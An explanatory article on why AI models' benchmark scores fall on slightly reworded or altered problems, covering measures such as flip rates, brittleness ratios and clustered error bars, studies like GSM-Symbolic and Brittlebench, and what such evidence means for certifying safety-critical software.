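# Why AI systems that score highly on benchmarks fail on slightly changed problems, and what this means for certifying safety-critical software

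## What are benchmark scores, small perturbations and assurance?

In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested two AI coding agents (language models that write, run and correct software by themselves) on 89 programming tasks from a published benchmark. They also tested the agents on versions of the same tasks with small changes to the requirements or the starting code. The success rate on the changed tasks was 13.3 percentage points lower for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 15.8 points lower for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

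Results like this matter to two fields that developed separately. Researchers in one field measure what AI systems can do, and they compare systems mostly with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Engineers in the other decide whether software is safe enough to brake a car or shut down a reactor, so they need evidence about situations that nobody has tried yet. Once an AI model becomes part of such software, its test scores become part of the evidence, and the engineers need to know exactly what those scores are evidence of.

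### What a score measures

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed list of problems. The unchanged tasks in the opening case come from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software jobs in 91 open-source projects, where a hand-written program checks whether each attempt produces the right behaviour. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports DeepSWE results as *pass@1*, the share of scored attempts that pass. Each system attempts every task four times, for a total of 452 attempts, so a pass@1 of 75% means that about 339 passed. The score estimates the chance that a single attempt at a random task from the list succeeds. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that AI companies consistently present progress as averages like this, so "reasoning ability" often means the share of correct final answers.

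An average score doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Suppose two agents both score 50%. One solves the same half of the tasks on every run and never solves the rest, while the other solves every task on half of its runs. A user could learn which tasks to give the first agent, but not the second, because it is equally likely to fail on any of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to average success rates. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes data in which the pattern appears. A group of language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about small tables and judgements on whether an argument is valid. Results on the table problems varied more from question to question than results on the arguments, but less across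 repeated attempts at the same question.

An agent's score also depends on its *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions during a test. The same model can score differently in another harness, so the choice of harness confounds comparisons between models, according to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the paper behind another coding benchmark. Developers often omit such details when they publish. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) looked at one week's releases in September and noted that the published figures alone would put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 for agentic coding. Marie thought this ranking much too simple because the companies had disclosed so little about harness, prompts and sampling.

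The *drop* is the score on the original problems minus the score on the changed ones. Qin and colleagues ran both sets of tasks in the same harness, so a change of harness cannot explain their drop of 13 to 16 points.

### Four kinds of small change

A *small perturbation* is a change to a problem's wording, numbers, requirements or surroundings that a competent person would handle easily. The changed problem is called a *variant* of the original. The right response to a variant depends on what has changed. Suppose a hospital pharmacy asks an AI agent how many days its vials will last. The agent opens the stock spreadsheet, sees that there are five boxes of 24 vials and that a ward uses six vials a day, and answers "20 days".

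| Kind of change | Variant of the pharmacy task | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning-preserving change | The request reads "How long untill we run out of vials?", typo included | The same answer: 20 days |
| New numbers or names | The ward uses eight vials a day | A recomputed answer by the same method: 15 days |
| Changed requirement | The pharmacy must keep one full box in reserve | A different solution, which first takes away a box: 16 days |
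| Changed surroundings | The spreadsheet now lists its columns in another order | The same goal by adjusted means: find the right column, then answer 20 days |

A *meaning-preserving change* leaves the correct answer the same. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of one customer writing "end my plan" and another writing "cancel my subscription". People often vary their wording like this, so an agent that handles only one of the two phrases is of little use to them. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classes such cases as robustness failures, in which performance looks adequate but turns out to be unstable. The survey includes models that answered logically equivalent questions differently when the phrasing or the order of the information changed.

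Changing the numbers in a problem helps to show whether an agent worked out its answer or remembered it. An agent that had seen the pharmacy question often enough in training could answer "20 days" from memory, and might still answer 20 when the ward uses eight vials. Nwadike and colleagues define memorisation similarly, as near-exact retrieval that typically works only when changes to the surface of a problem are small. Changing the names is a milder test, because the answer is still 20 if the vials become syringes.

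An edit that changes the answer can look exactly like a harmless rewording. The benchmark WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. Qin and colleagues cite a pair in which Sarah is a much better surgeon than Maria, and the system must say who always gets the easier cases. The answer is Maria, but it becomes Sarah when "easier" is replaced with "harder". A system that ignored small edits would do well on every test of harmless rewording and fail on this one. Robustness therefore has to include changing the output when the correct answer changes. An *answer-changing change* is any perturbation after which a different answer or solution is correct, which includes most changes to a problem's numbers as well as changed requirements.

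A changed software requirement may be as small as a rule that filenames must be in lowercase, one of the modifications behind the opening case. A change may also make the problem harder. The reserve box adds a step to the pharmacy sum, and some people who got the original right would also get the variant wrong. A drop in scores on changed requirements therefore need not come entirely from a weakness specific to AI systems.

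Some perturbations change the environment in which the system works but not the request. For software agents, Rabanser and colleagues list reordered data fields, new date formats and renamed parameters in a tool's interface. For a robot arm, the change could be a cup placed ten centimetres further to the left. Rabanser and colleagues treat outright faults, such as a tool that stops responding, separately. An agent may be able to handle reordered fields by checking their names again, but when a tool stops responding, it needs to retry or find another way to do the task.

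### Natural changes, attacks and new problems

The changes in the pharmacy example (typing errors, higher vial use in winter and a tidied spreadsheet) are *natural* perturbations. An *adversarial* perturbation comes from someone searching for an edit that will make the system fail. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for judging agents, lists robustness to engineered attacks separately from robustness to faults, surroundings and instructions. Rabanser and colleagues do not include attacks in their measurements.

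*Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a search for small edits to test questions that change one target model's answer but not those of several reference models. The questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B each took a turn as the target, and the target's accuracy fell by 38 to 44 percentage points. The reference models lost at most 4 points, and models not used in the search lost at most 10.

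All three targets are small models, and the edits that made Qwen fail often corrupted a key term of the subject, which might confuse a human reader too. For Gemma, a near-synonym or a change of capitalisation could be enough. The 38 to 44 points show that harmful edits exist and that a determined search can find them. They do not measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one by accident, and that rate could be far lower. If strangers can reach a system and profit from breaking it, harmful edits are a serious problem even if they are rare. For a detector sealed inside a machine, the rate at which such changes occur naturally usually matters more.

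A perturbed problem also differs from a wholly new one, although researchers use both to check whether a high score reflects real ability. Leakage and benchmark-targeted training can each raise a score without improving that ability. *Leakage* occurs when a benchmark's own problems, answers or hidden tests get into a model's training data. *Benchmark-targeted training* prepares a model for one benchmark's style and tasks without using its test problems. Qin and colleagues treat a high score that doesn't carry over to perturbed or newly written problems as a sign of benchmark-targeted training.

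The two checks can disagree. An agent might solve a new question about stock, which has no old answer to confuse it with, and still answer "20 days" to the altered question about vials. New problems may also be harder or easier than the old ones. A variant shares nearly everything with its original, so a failure on it suggests that the changed feature is responsible.

### What safety engineers mean by assurance

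Safety engineers begin with a system's *operating conditions*, which are the inputs, surroundings, equipment and users it will meet in service. For camera software that detects pedestrians and brakes a car for them, these include the light, the weather, the streets, the camera and any dirt or scratches on it, the driver, and the people who step off the kerb. An *operational profile* assigns a probability to each condition, for instance 80% dry daylight, 15% rain by day and 5% dusk.

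*Assurance* is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true, and the claim has to specify the conditions under which it holds. For example, a maker could gather evidence that "the software misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000, in daylight, on dry city streets", but "the software detects pedestrians" is too vague to support or refute.

The maker sets out the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Test results are only part of this argument. The maker may also rely on a driver who can take over, or on a *guard*, a simpler and better understood component that checks or overrides a less trusted one. In this car, the guard could be a radar system that brakes for any solid object close ahead.

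*Certification* is the formal decision, by an authority or an accredited body, that a product meets set requirements. If the authority approves the detector for daylight, the approval does not cover use at night. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) mentions keeping self-driving cars to sunny, dry regions as one way to reduce risk. The car then meets fewer situations that it handles badly, although the limit does not improve the software.

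A benchmark average is fairly weak evidence by comparison. It gives every problem the same weight, but daylight and dusk have very different weights in the profile, and if those weights shift, the expected failure rate can change while the software stays the same. A pass-or-fail average also does not distinguish a harmless error from a fatal one. According to Rabanser and colleagues, certification in fields such as aviation and nuclear power requires a system to behave consistently, fail with bounded consequences and degrade predictably under stress. A mean success rate does not show whether a system meets any of these requirements.

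Safety standards and AI benchmarks also deal with failure rates of very different sizes. Engineers rate protective equipment that rarely has to act by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when called on once, under a stated operational profile. According to Lohn, the strictest level in the general industrial standard IEC 61508 corresponds to about one failure in 10,000 uses. The agents in the opening case failed in roughly 16 to 38 of every 100 attempts, though they were doing long programming jobs, which protective systems don't have to do.

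### From tested cases to untested ones

Benchmark researchers and safety engineers thus both ask what they can conclude about nearby untested cases from success on tested ones.

Part of this question has a statistical answer. NIST distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators can estimate generalized accuracy from benchmark results, but with wider margins of error. As a result, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

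The estimate holds only if the benchmark's questions fairly represent that wider universe. Photographs of traffic at noon, for example, do not represent traffic at dusk. Lohn makes the same complaint about the usual way of testing machine-learning models, in which developers hold back part of their data for the test. This test data almost always comes from the same pool as the training data, so a good result gives little information about situations outside that pool.

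Outside the tested cases, assurance depends on how performance changes with distance from them. Engineers can rely on a bridge that holds ten tonnes to hold nine. Software offers no such guarantee, because one altered character can send a program down a different path. Lohn argued from experiments in 2020 that neural networks were less brittle than their reputation suggested, because their performance declined gradually as inputs moved away from the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of humans. The opening case partly fits this finding, since 62.5% and 68.0% of the attempts on changed tasks still passed. But a gradual decline in the average can include abrupt failures on single cases, as when a change of capitalisation flips a model's answer, and whoever writes the safety case for a pedestrian detector has to account for those failures too.

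## How is the drop on modified problems measured?

An average drop doesn't show whether a system fails on the same problems every time, so researchers also use several other measures. These are all calculated from the same table of results, which has a row for each *problem family* (an original problem and its variants). Each cell in a row is 1 if the system solved that version of the problem and 0 if it didn't.

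### Drops and flips

The *mean drop* is the difference between two averages, and the *relative drop* expresses it as a share of the original score:

mean drop = original score − variant score

relative drop = (original score − variant score) ÷ original score

In Qin and colleagues' test, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, a drop of 15.8 points, or 19% in relative terms. A safety engineer would look at the failures, which doubled from about 16% to 32% of attempts. A fall from 20% to 4% is nearly the same size in points, but it is a relative drop of 80%, and failures rise by only a fifth, from 80% to 96%.

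Princeton's *Methodology*, a page on how the university scores the reliability of AI agents, divides the variant score by the original score and caps the result at 1. A system that does better on the variants therefore gets no credit for it. The cap can also make random variation look like fragility. If the changes make no difference to a system, its ratio will still land a little above 1 on some tests and a little below on others. The cap lowers the ratios above 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average comes out below 1.

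The *worst case* over variants is the drop to the lowest score under any of the changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts meaning-preserving changes into groups, such as word-level damage or padding around the prompt, and reports the worst-case drop and the range between the best and worst scores for each group. The worst-case drop tends to grow with the number of changes, even if none of them affects performance. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of solving each problem, however it is worded, and researchers apply four kinds of change to 100 problems. Chance alone will typically move each of the four scores about 4 points from 80%, and the lowest will average about 76%.

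Counting *flips* shows what lies behind a drop. Some families are *lost*, because the system solves the original and fails the variant, and others are *gained*:

mean drop = share lost − share gained

flip rate = share lost + share gained

Suppose two agents each solve 80 of 100 problems but only 70 of the variants, with one variant per problem. The first agent fails the variants of 13 problems it had solved and solves the variants of 3 it had failed, so 16% of its results flip. The second loses 25 and gains 15 in the same way, so 40% flip. Both scores drop by ten points, but the second agent's answers are much less stable, and its drop is weaker evidence that the variants are harder for it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes the sign test, which checks whether two models really differ and works equally well for one model on two versions of a test. It gives the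 probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each flip were equally likely to go in either direction. That probability is about 2% for the first agent and about 15% for the second, and most researchers would not accept the second result as evidence of a drop.

### Two models with the same average

The *all-variants score* is the share of families in which the system solves every variant. Suppose two models each take a test of 100 families with four variants per family. Model A always solves every variant in the same 80 families and none in the other 20. Model B solves each variant independently with probability 0.8.

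| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variants solved | 80% | 80% |
| All-variants score | 80% | 0.8⁴, about 41% |
| Families with at least one variant solved | 80% | 1 − 0.2⁴, about 99.8% |

As with the two agents that both scored 50%, a user can learn which problems to give Model A, but can't learn this for Model B. The all-variants score shows this difference, but it also depends on the number of variants in each family. With ten variants, Model B would score 11% and Model A would still score 80%, so two tests should be compared on this score only if their families have the same number of variants.

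*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of agents, contains an inequality that has the two models as its extremes. If repeated trials share some hidden factor, such as the difficulty of the family, the chance that all k succeed is at least the average success rate to the power k and at most the average success rate. With four trials and an average of 80%, that chance is between 41% and 80%. The inequality assumes that the trials are interchangeable, and variants may not be. Suppose each family has four variants, and a system fails the one with typing errors in 80 of the 100 families but solves everything else. It still solves 80% of all variants, but its all-variants score is 20%, below the 41% minimum.

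The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at one unchanged problem. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks for agents, introduced pass^k. Its argument was that pass@k suits work like programming, where tests can pick out the good attempt, whereas a customer-service agent has to get each conversation right. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the unbiased estimates are

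pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The final figures are averages over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, those attempts form six pairs. Every pair contains a success, so pass@2 is 100%, but only three pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 50%. Squaring the observed rate of 75% would give 56%, which is slightly too high on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, uses 20 attempts per task, and with that many the two methods differ by only about one point in a case like this.

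With k = 1, both measures reduce to pass@1, the ordinary success rate. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many papers that report only pass@1, too often from a single run. A perfect record over a few runs can also mislead. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that when every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, the estimated error of pass@k is zero, even though the true probability may not be exactly one or zero. Model B, for example, would succeed on all four attempts on 41% of problems.

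### Splitting the variance

The difference between Models A and B can be put into a single number. Let Y be the result (1 or 0) on a randomly chosen variant, p the average result within its family, and M the average over the whole test. Then

Y − M = (Y − p) + (p − M)

Squaring both sides and averaging over all variants gives the variance of Y on the left and three terms on the right. One of these is twice the average of (Y − p) × (p − M). It is zero, because within any one family Y − p averages to zero while p − M stays fixed. What remains is the *law of total variance*, in which E stands for an average and the bar means "within a given item":

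Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|item]) + E[Var(Y|item)]

The first term on the right is large when some problems are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is large when results differ between versions of the same problem, and for results of 1 or 0 it equals the average of p(1 − p). Romanou and colleagues read the two terms as item difficulty and sensitivity to wording, and define a *brittleness* score as the second term's share of the total:

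brittleness ratio = E[Var(Y|item)] ÷ Var(Y)

For a model tested on several benchmarks, they add up the numerators and the denominators separately before dividing.

Both example models have a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. For Model A, p is 1 in 80 families and 0 in the other 20. The difficulty term is therefore 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and the wording term and the ratio are both zero. For Model B, p is 0.8 in every family, so the difficulty term is zero, the wording term is 0.16 and the ratio is 1.

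The ratio is informative only alongside the score, because it does not measure how often a system fails. A model that solved every variant with probability 0.99 would also have a ratio of 1, because its few failures would not cluster in particular families. Its total variance would be only about 0.01.

Estimating this ratio from a handful of variants needs a correction. With four variants per family, Model B will by luck solve all four in some families and two or three in others, which makes some families look harder. On average the raw calculation gives 0.04 for difficulty and 0.12 for wording, a ratio of 0.75 where the true value is 1. The correction, which Wang derives for repeated runs, divides the within-family variance by one less than the number of results per family and moves that amount from the difficulty term to the wording term. Here the amount is 0.12 ÷ 3 = 0.04, and moving it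 gives the correct values of 0 and 0.16. When Wang compared pairs of models on a mathematics benchmark with five answers per question, omitting the correction made the estimated question-to-question variance wrong by about 70%, and adding more questions did not help.

### One run per variant

Model B's description could fit two different models. One has results that vary randomly between runs, and it solves each variant 80% of the time regardless of wording. The other is perfectly repeatable, always solving four-fifths of the wordings and never the rest. If researchers run each variant once, both models produce the same table of results and a brittleness ratio of 1.

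Repeated runs tell them apart, because the variance then splits into three terms:

Var(Y) = item difficulty + sensitivity to wording + variation between runs

The last term is the average variance among runs of the same text. The three terms are 0, 0 and 0.16 for the random model, and 0, 0.16 and 0 for the repeatable one. Romanou and colleagues also derive this version, but they ran each variant only once, so they treat their wording term as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

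Two runs of the random Model B on the same text disagree on 32% of problems (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and comparing one run on the originals with one on the variants would give the same flip rate. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

If the budget doesn't allow many runs per variant, a researcher can at least rerun the unchanged originals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, a null test that compares two samples from the same model, so any apparent difference must be noise. In a study of modified problems, this check shows how often answers switch between right and wrong when the problems haven't changed.

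Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting a model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks its words, to zero just to reduce noise. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and may only turn variation between runs into variation between questions. It can also exaggerate the difference between a problem and its variant. Suppose a model gets a true-or-false question right 51% of the time in its original wording and 49% of the time in a paraphrase. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so it is always right on the original and always wrong on the paraphrase. That result is accurate if the system will run at temperature zero in service, but otherwise it overstates a two-point difference.

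### Error bars

The *standard error* of a score is the typical size of its chance error. For n independent problems and a score of p, it is the square root of p(1 − p) ÷ n, so it is larger on small tests. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the score. AIME, an American mathematics contest that AI developers use as a benchmark, has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points, and the standard error at a score of 80% is 7 points. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of a method for training reasoning models, Robert and Qader (2026) cite spreads of up to 15 points between two runs that differed only in their random seed. They regard a 3-point gain from a single run as usually noise.

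Researchers can reduce this error by using *paired comparison*, which means taking the difference within each family before averaging. The first agent above went from 80 to 70 correct answers by losing 13 problems and gaining 3. If its scores are treated as two unrelated tests, they have standard errors of 4.0 and 4.6 points. These combine to 6.1 points, so a drop of 10 could be chance. But most problems had the same result both times, so their paired difference is zero. The variance of the paired differences is the flip rate minus the square of the drop, 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15, which gives a standard error of 3.9 points. The interval now runs from about 2 to 18 points and excludes zero. Pairing does not reduce the error for the second agent, which had 40 flips.

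Averaging several runs per problem narrows the interval further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing plus averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Extra runs cannot remove the error that comes from having a limited number of problems. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, even with no variation between runs. A benchmark of about a hundred coding tasks is well suited to finding drops of 15 points but not drops of 3.

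Results on variants of the same problem may be correlated, which can make the usual standard error too small. The test of Models A and B has 400 results, and the formula for independent problems gives a standard error of 2 points. That is right for Model B. But Model A's four results per family are always identical, so they count as only 100 independent results, and its standard error is 4 points. *Clustered* standard errors add a term for how strongly results within a family are correlated. Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, on a reading test with many questions about each passage. On another reading test it made only a 10% difference.

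If every family has the same number of variants, a simple procedure accounts for both pairing and clustering. The researcher calculates one drop per family, the original's result minus the average of its variants, and then takes the standard error of those 100 drops. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does the equivalent by resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases. The paper also cites Solomon Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

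### Drops that the test itself creates

A comparison can be unfair even with narrow error bars, for example if researchers choose only original problems that a model has solved, reasoning that only these can show a loss. Suppose a researcher runs the random version of Model B once on 100 problems, keeps the 80 or so that it solved, and writes variants of those. The model scores 100% on the originals by construction and about 80% on the variants, so its score appears to drop by 20 points even though wording does not affect it. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Choosing problems that the model had failed would create an equally false gain.

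To avoid inflating the baseline, researchers can select problems using one run and measure the baseline with new runs, or choose the problems before running any model. A published score can also be too high a baseline if it is the best of several. Robert and Qader give the example of a small Qwen model that scored 43.9% on AIME 2025 at its best point in training but 41.1% at the end. Using 43.9% as the baseline for the finished model would add 2.8 percentage points to the measured drop.

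Variants can also be harder than their originals, or ambiguous. When a change is meant to preserve meaning, checkers can ask whether the question still has the same answer and still contains everything needed to reach it. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 2,400 examples of the four riskiest kinds of change, and three human experts labelled a smaller sample. The model found five faulty variants, including one where a typing change had broken up "greater than". Even if each of the five had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, they would account for only 0.2 points of drop. This check does not show whether a question has become harder to read. Romanou and colleagues also suggest that using GPT-4o to write their paraphrases may have made questions easier by standardising the language, which would hide part of a drop.

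*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) adds a control for the strength of a change. The study grades variants on five levels of severity and uses only those that pass a validity check. For most kinds of change, a program measures how much of the text differs and assigns the variant to the matching level, even if it was generated for a different one. The study also defines a *collapse point*, the lowest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its own score on unchanged problems. The threshold is therefore 76% for a model that scores 95% on unchanged problems and 40% for one that scores 50%.

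Checking that the meaning is unchanged doesn't help with variants that change the answer, such as the pharmacy task with its extra step. For these, the most direct control is to have competent people solve both versions under the same conditions. If their score falls by 5 points and the model's falls by 15, at most about 10 points of the model's drop reflect a weakness particular to the model.

Refusals and breakdowns also cause false drops. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts interface errors and other system faults as failed attempts. This is reasonable for a user who wants the job done, but misleading as a measure of how well a model copes with changed tasks. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 originals and 70 of their 100 variants, and 10 of its 30 failures on the variants are refusals or server faults. The drop is 10 points if those count as errors and about 2 points if they are left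 out. Leaving them out can inflate the score of a model that refuses hard cases, so the best control is to repeat attempts that broke down for outside reasons and report refusals separately. Sometimes refusing is correct. Golsefid includes variants with no answer, such as those missing an essential number, and gives full marks to a model that points this out.

The answer key may also be wrong. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a full human review would follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June and addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left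 338.

Scores rose across the board after the corrections, but the ranking of the models stayed similar, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported. Simple arithmetic shows how that can happen. If a share e of the keys is wrong, and a correct answer never matches a wrong key, then

observed score = (1 − e) × true score

If 40% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that should score 90% scores 54%, and one that should score 70% scores 42%. The ranking stays the same, but both scores are far too low and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. These figures are only an illustration, since an error in a problem doesn't always make its answer key wrong. The ranking is also reliable only if the errors are spread evenly. If they are mostly in the hardest problems, the strongest models lose the most points, and a model that had learned the wrong keys through leakage would gain points from them.

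Wrong answer keys affect the measured drop differently depending on the kind of variant. A paraphrase uses the same key as the original, so if the key is wrong, correct answers to both versions are marked wrong and the drop looks smaller. With 40% of keys wrong, a true drop of 10 points would appear as 6. A variant with new numbers needs a new key, and mistakes in that key lower only the variant score, which makes the drop look larger. The control in both cases is to have someone solve the originals and variants again without seeing the keys, and to correct or remove an original and all its variants if any of their keys is wrong.

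Changes in wording are more likely than faulty answer keys to change how models rank, because they affect some models more than others. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Each variant was run only once, so some of those swaps may be noise between models of nearly equal ability.

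## How far do scores fall when questions are reworded or altered?

Much of the debate about altered questions goes back to *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study that Apple researchers published that October. They started from GSM8K, a benchmark of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template in 50 ways to make 50 new tests of 100 questions each. The new questions needed the same reasoning steps as the originals. The researchers tested 25 models, giving them eight worked examples before each question and having them write out their solutions step by step.

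### New names and numbers

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new tests. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names, which made little difference. The drop varied by model and was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Scores also varied between the 50 tests, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

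Chance can produce a spread of this size. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each question, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions would typically be about 18 points apart. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, used the Apple paper as a case study in why such results need basic statistical analysis.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open-weight models with a statistical method that allows each question its own difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple team had tried to keep the ranges similar. After accounting for this, the change was no longer significant for half of those 8 models. Some models therefore seem to have had trouble calculating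 with larger numbers, which is a different weakness from relying on remembered answers.

These corrections undermine the claim that language models in general score lower when the numbers in a question are changed, but the other 12 models may still have been affected. With only 100 original questions, the baseline score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the rerun could easily have missed a drop of a few points.

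The "Alice in Wonderland" problem gives much clearer evidence, because scores on different versions of it vary by far more than chance allows. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. If she has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions that differ only in their numbers, none above seven, and gave each to GPT-4 (the June 2023 release) 60 times with each of three sets of instructions. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, whichever instructions it received.

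Nezhurina and colleagues also checked whether the models could do the separate steps. They kept the sentence about Alice's family but asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer as the original question. The models solved this and other control questions consistently in all four versions, so neither the small numbers nor the family vocabulary explains the failures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did better on the original question, but the scores of o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still varied widely across versions of the problem. All these models date from early 2025 or before. The experiment covers only one small group of related puzzles, so it shows how large the swings can be but not how common they are.

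### A clause that changes nothing

The Apple paper's best-known result comes from a separate test, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause to questions that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell for every model tested, by more than 65 points for Phi-3-mini and from 94.9% to 63.0% for GPT-4o. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, mostly didn't help.

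Apple did not release these questions. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to recreate the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses, and scores fell by almost the same amount as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117. One rejected clause mentioned that an item had cost €12 "last month", which left two prices in the question. On the 117 approved questions, scores fell by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops differed significantly from zero.

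The recreated test included the version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple paper came out. That model's drop also disappeared, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. Many of the extra clauses were probably ambiguous, and the models reasonably guessed that the information mattered. This explanation calls for caution, because the check may have removed the most tempting clauses along with the ambiguous ones. A second AI checker often disagreed with the first about borderline cases, though the drops were insignificant with its selection too. The kiwi question from the original paper also seems clear, because small kiwis still count as kiwis.

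Ambiguity also doesn't explain a later result on the same 100 GSM8K problems. Golsefid added sentences that an AI had judged irrelevant. GPT-4o mini scored 89% on the unchanged problems and 68% with the added sentences, using a score that gives more weight to heavily changed questions. The other three models' scores changed little or not at all: o4-mini went from 98% to 97%, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 94%, and the small Phi-4-mini stayed at about 72%.

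### Typing errors, padding and paraphrases

Brittlebench (revised in October 2026 by a team led by Meta) changes only how a question looks and keeps its numbers the same. Word-level changes include typing errors, split words and extra spaces. Padding puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the question, and added context may be an emotional phrase or an invented persona. Romanou and colleagues applied these changes to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows each model's drop in score, in percentage points, under the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

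| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Damaged words lowered the scores of large commercial models about as much as those of small open ones, while padding caused large drops mainly in open models. The table gives the worst change in each group, so a typical user would see smaller drops. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, by about 2 points. Combining changes can lower scores much more, and some pairs reduced Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by up to about 45%. Faulty variants are unlikely to explain these drops, because the check on meaning found so few.

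GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its row does not show how well it can do with more time to think. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step about questions with the most harmful word-level changes. Its accuracy improved, but its average drop only shrank from 2.8 to 2.4 points. More reasoning might help GPT-5 more, but Brittlebench doesn't test this.

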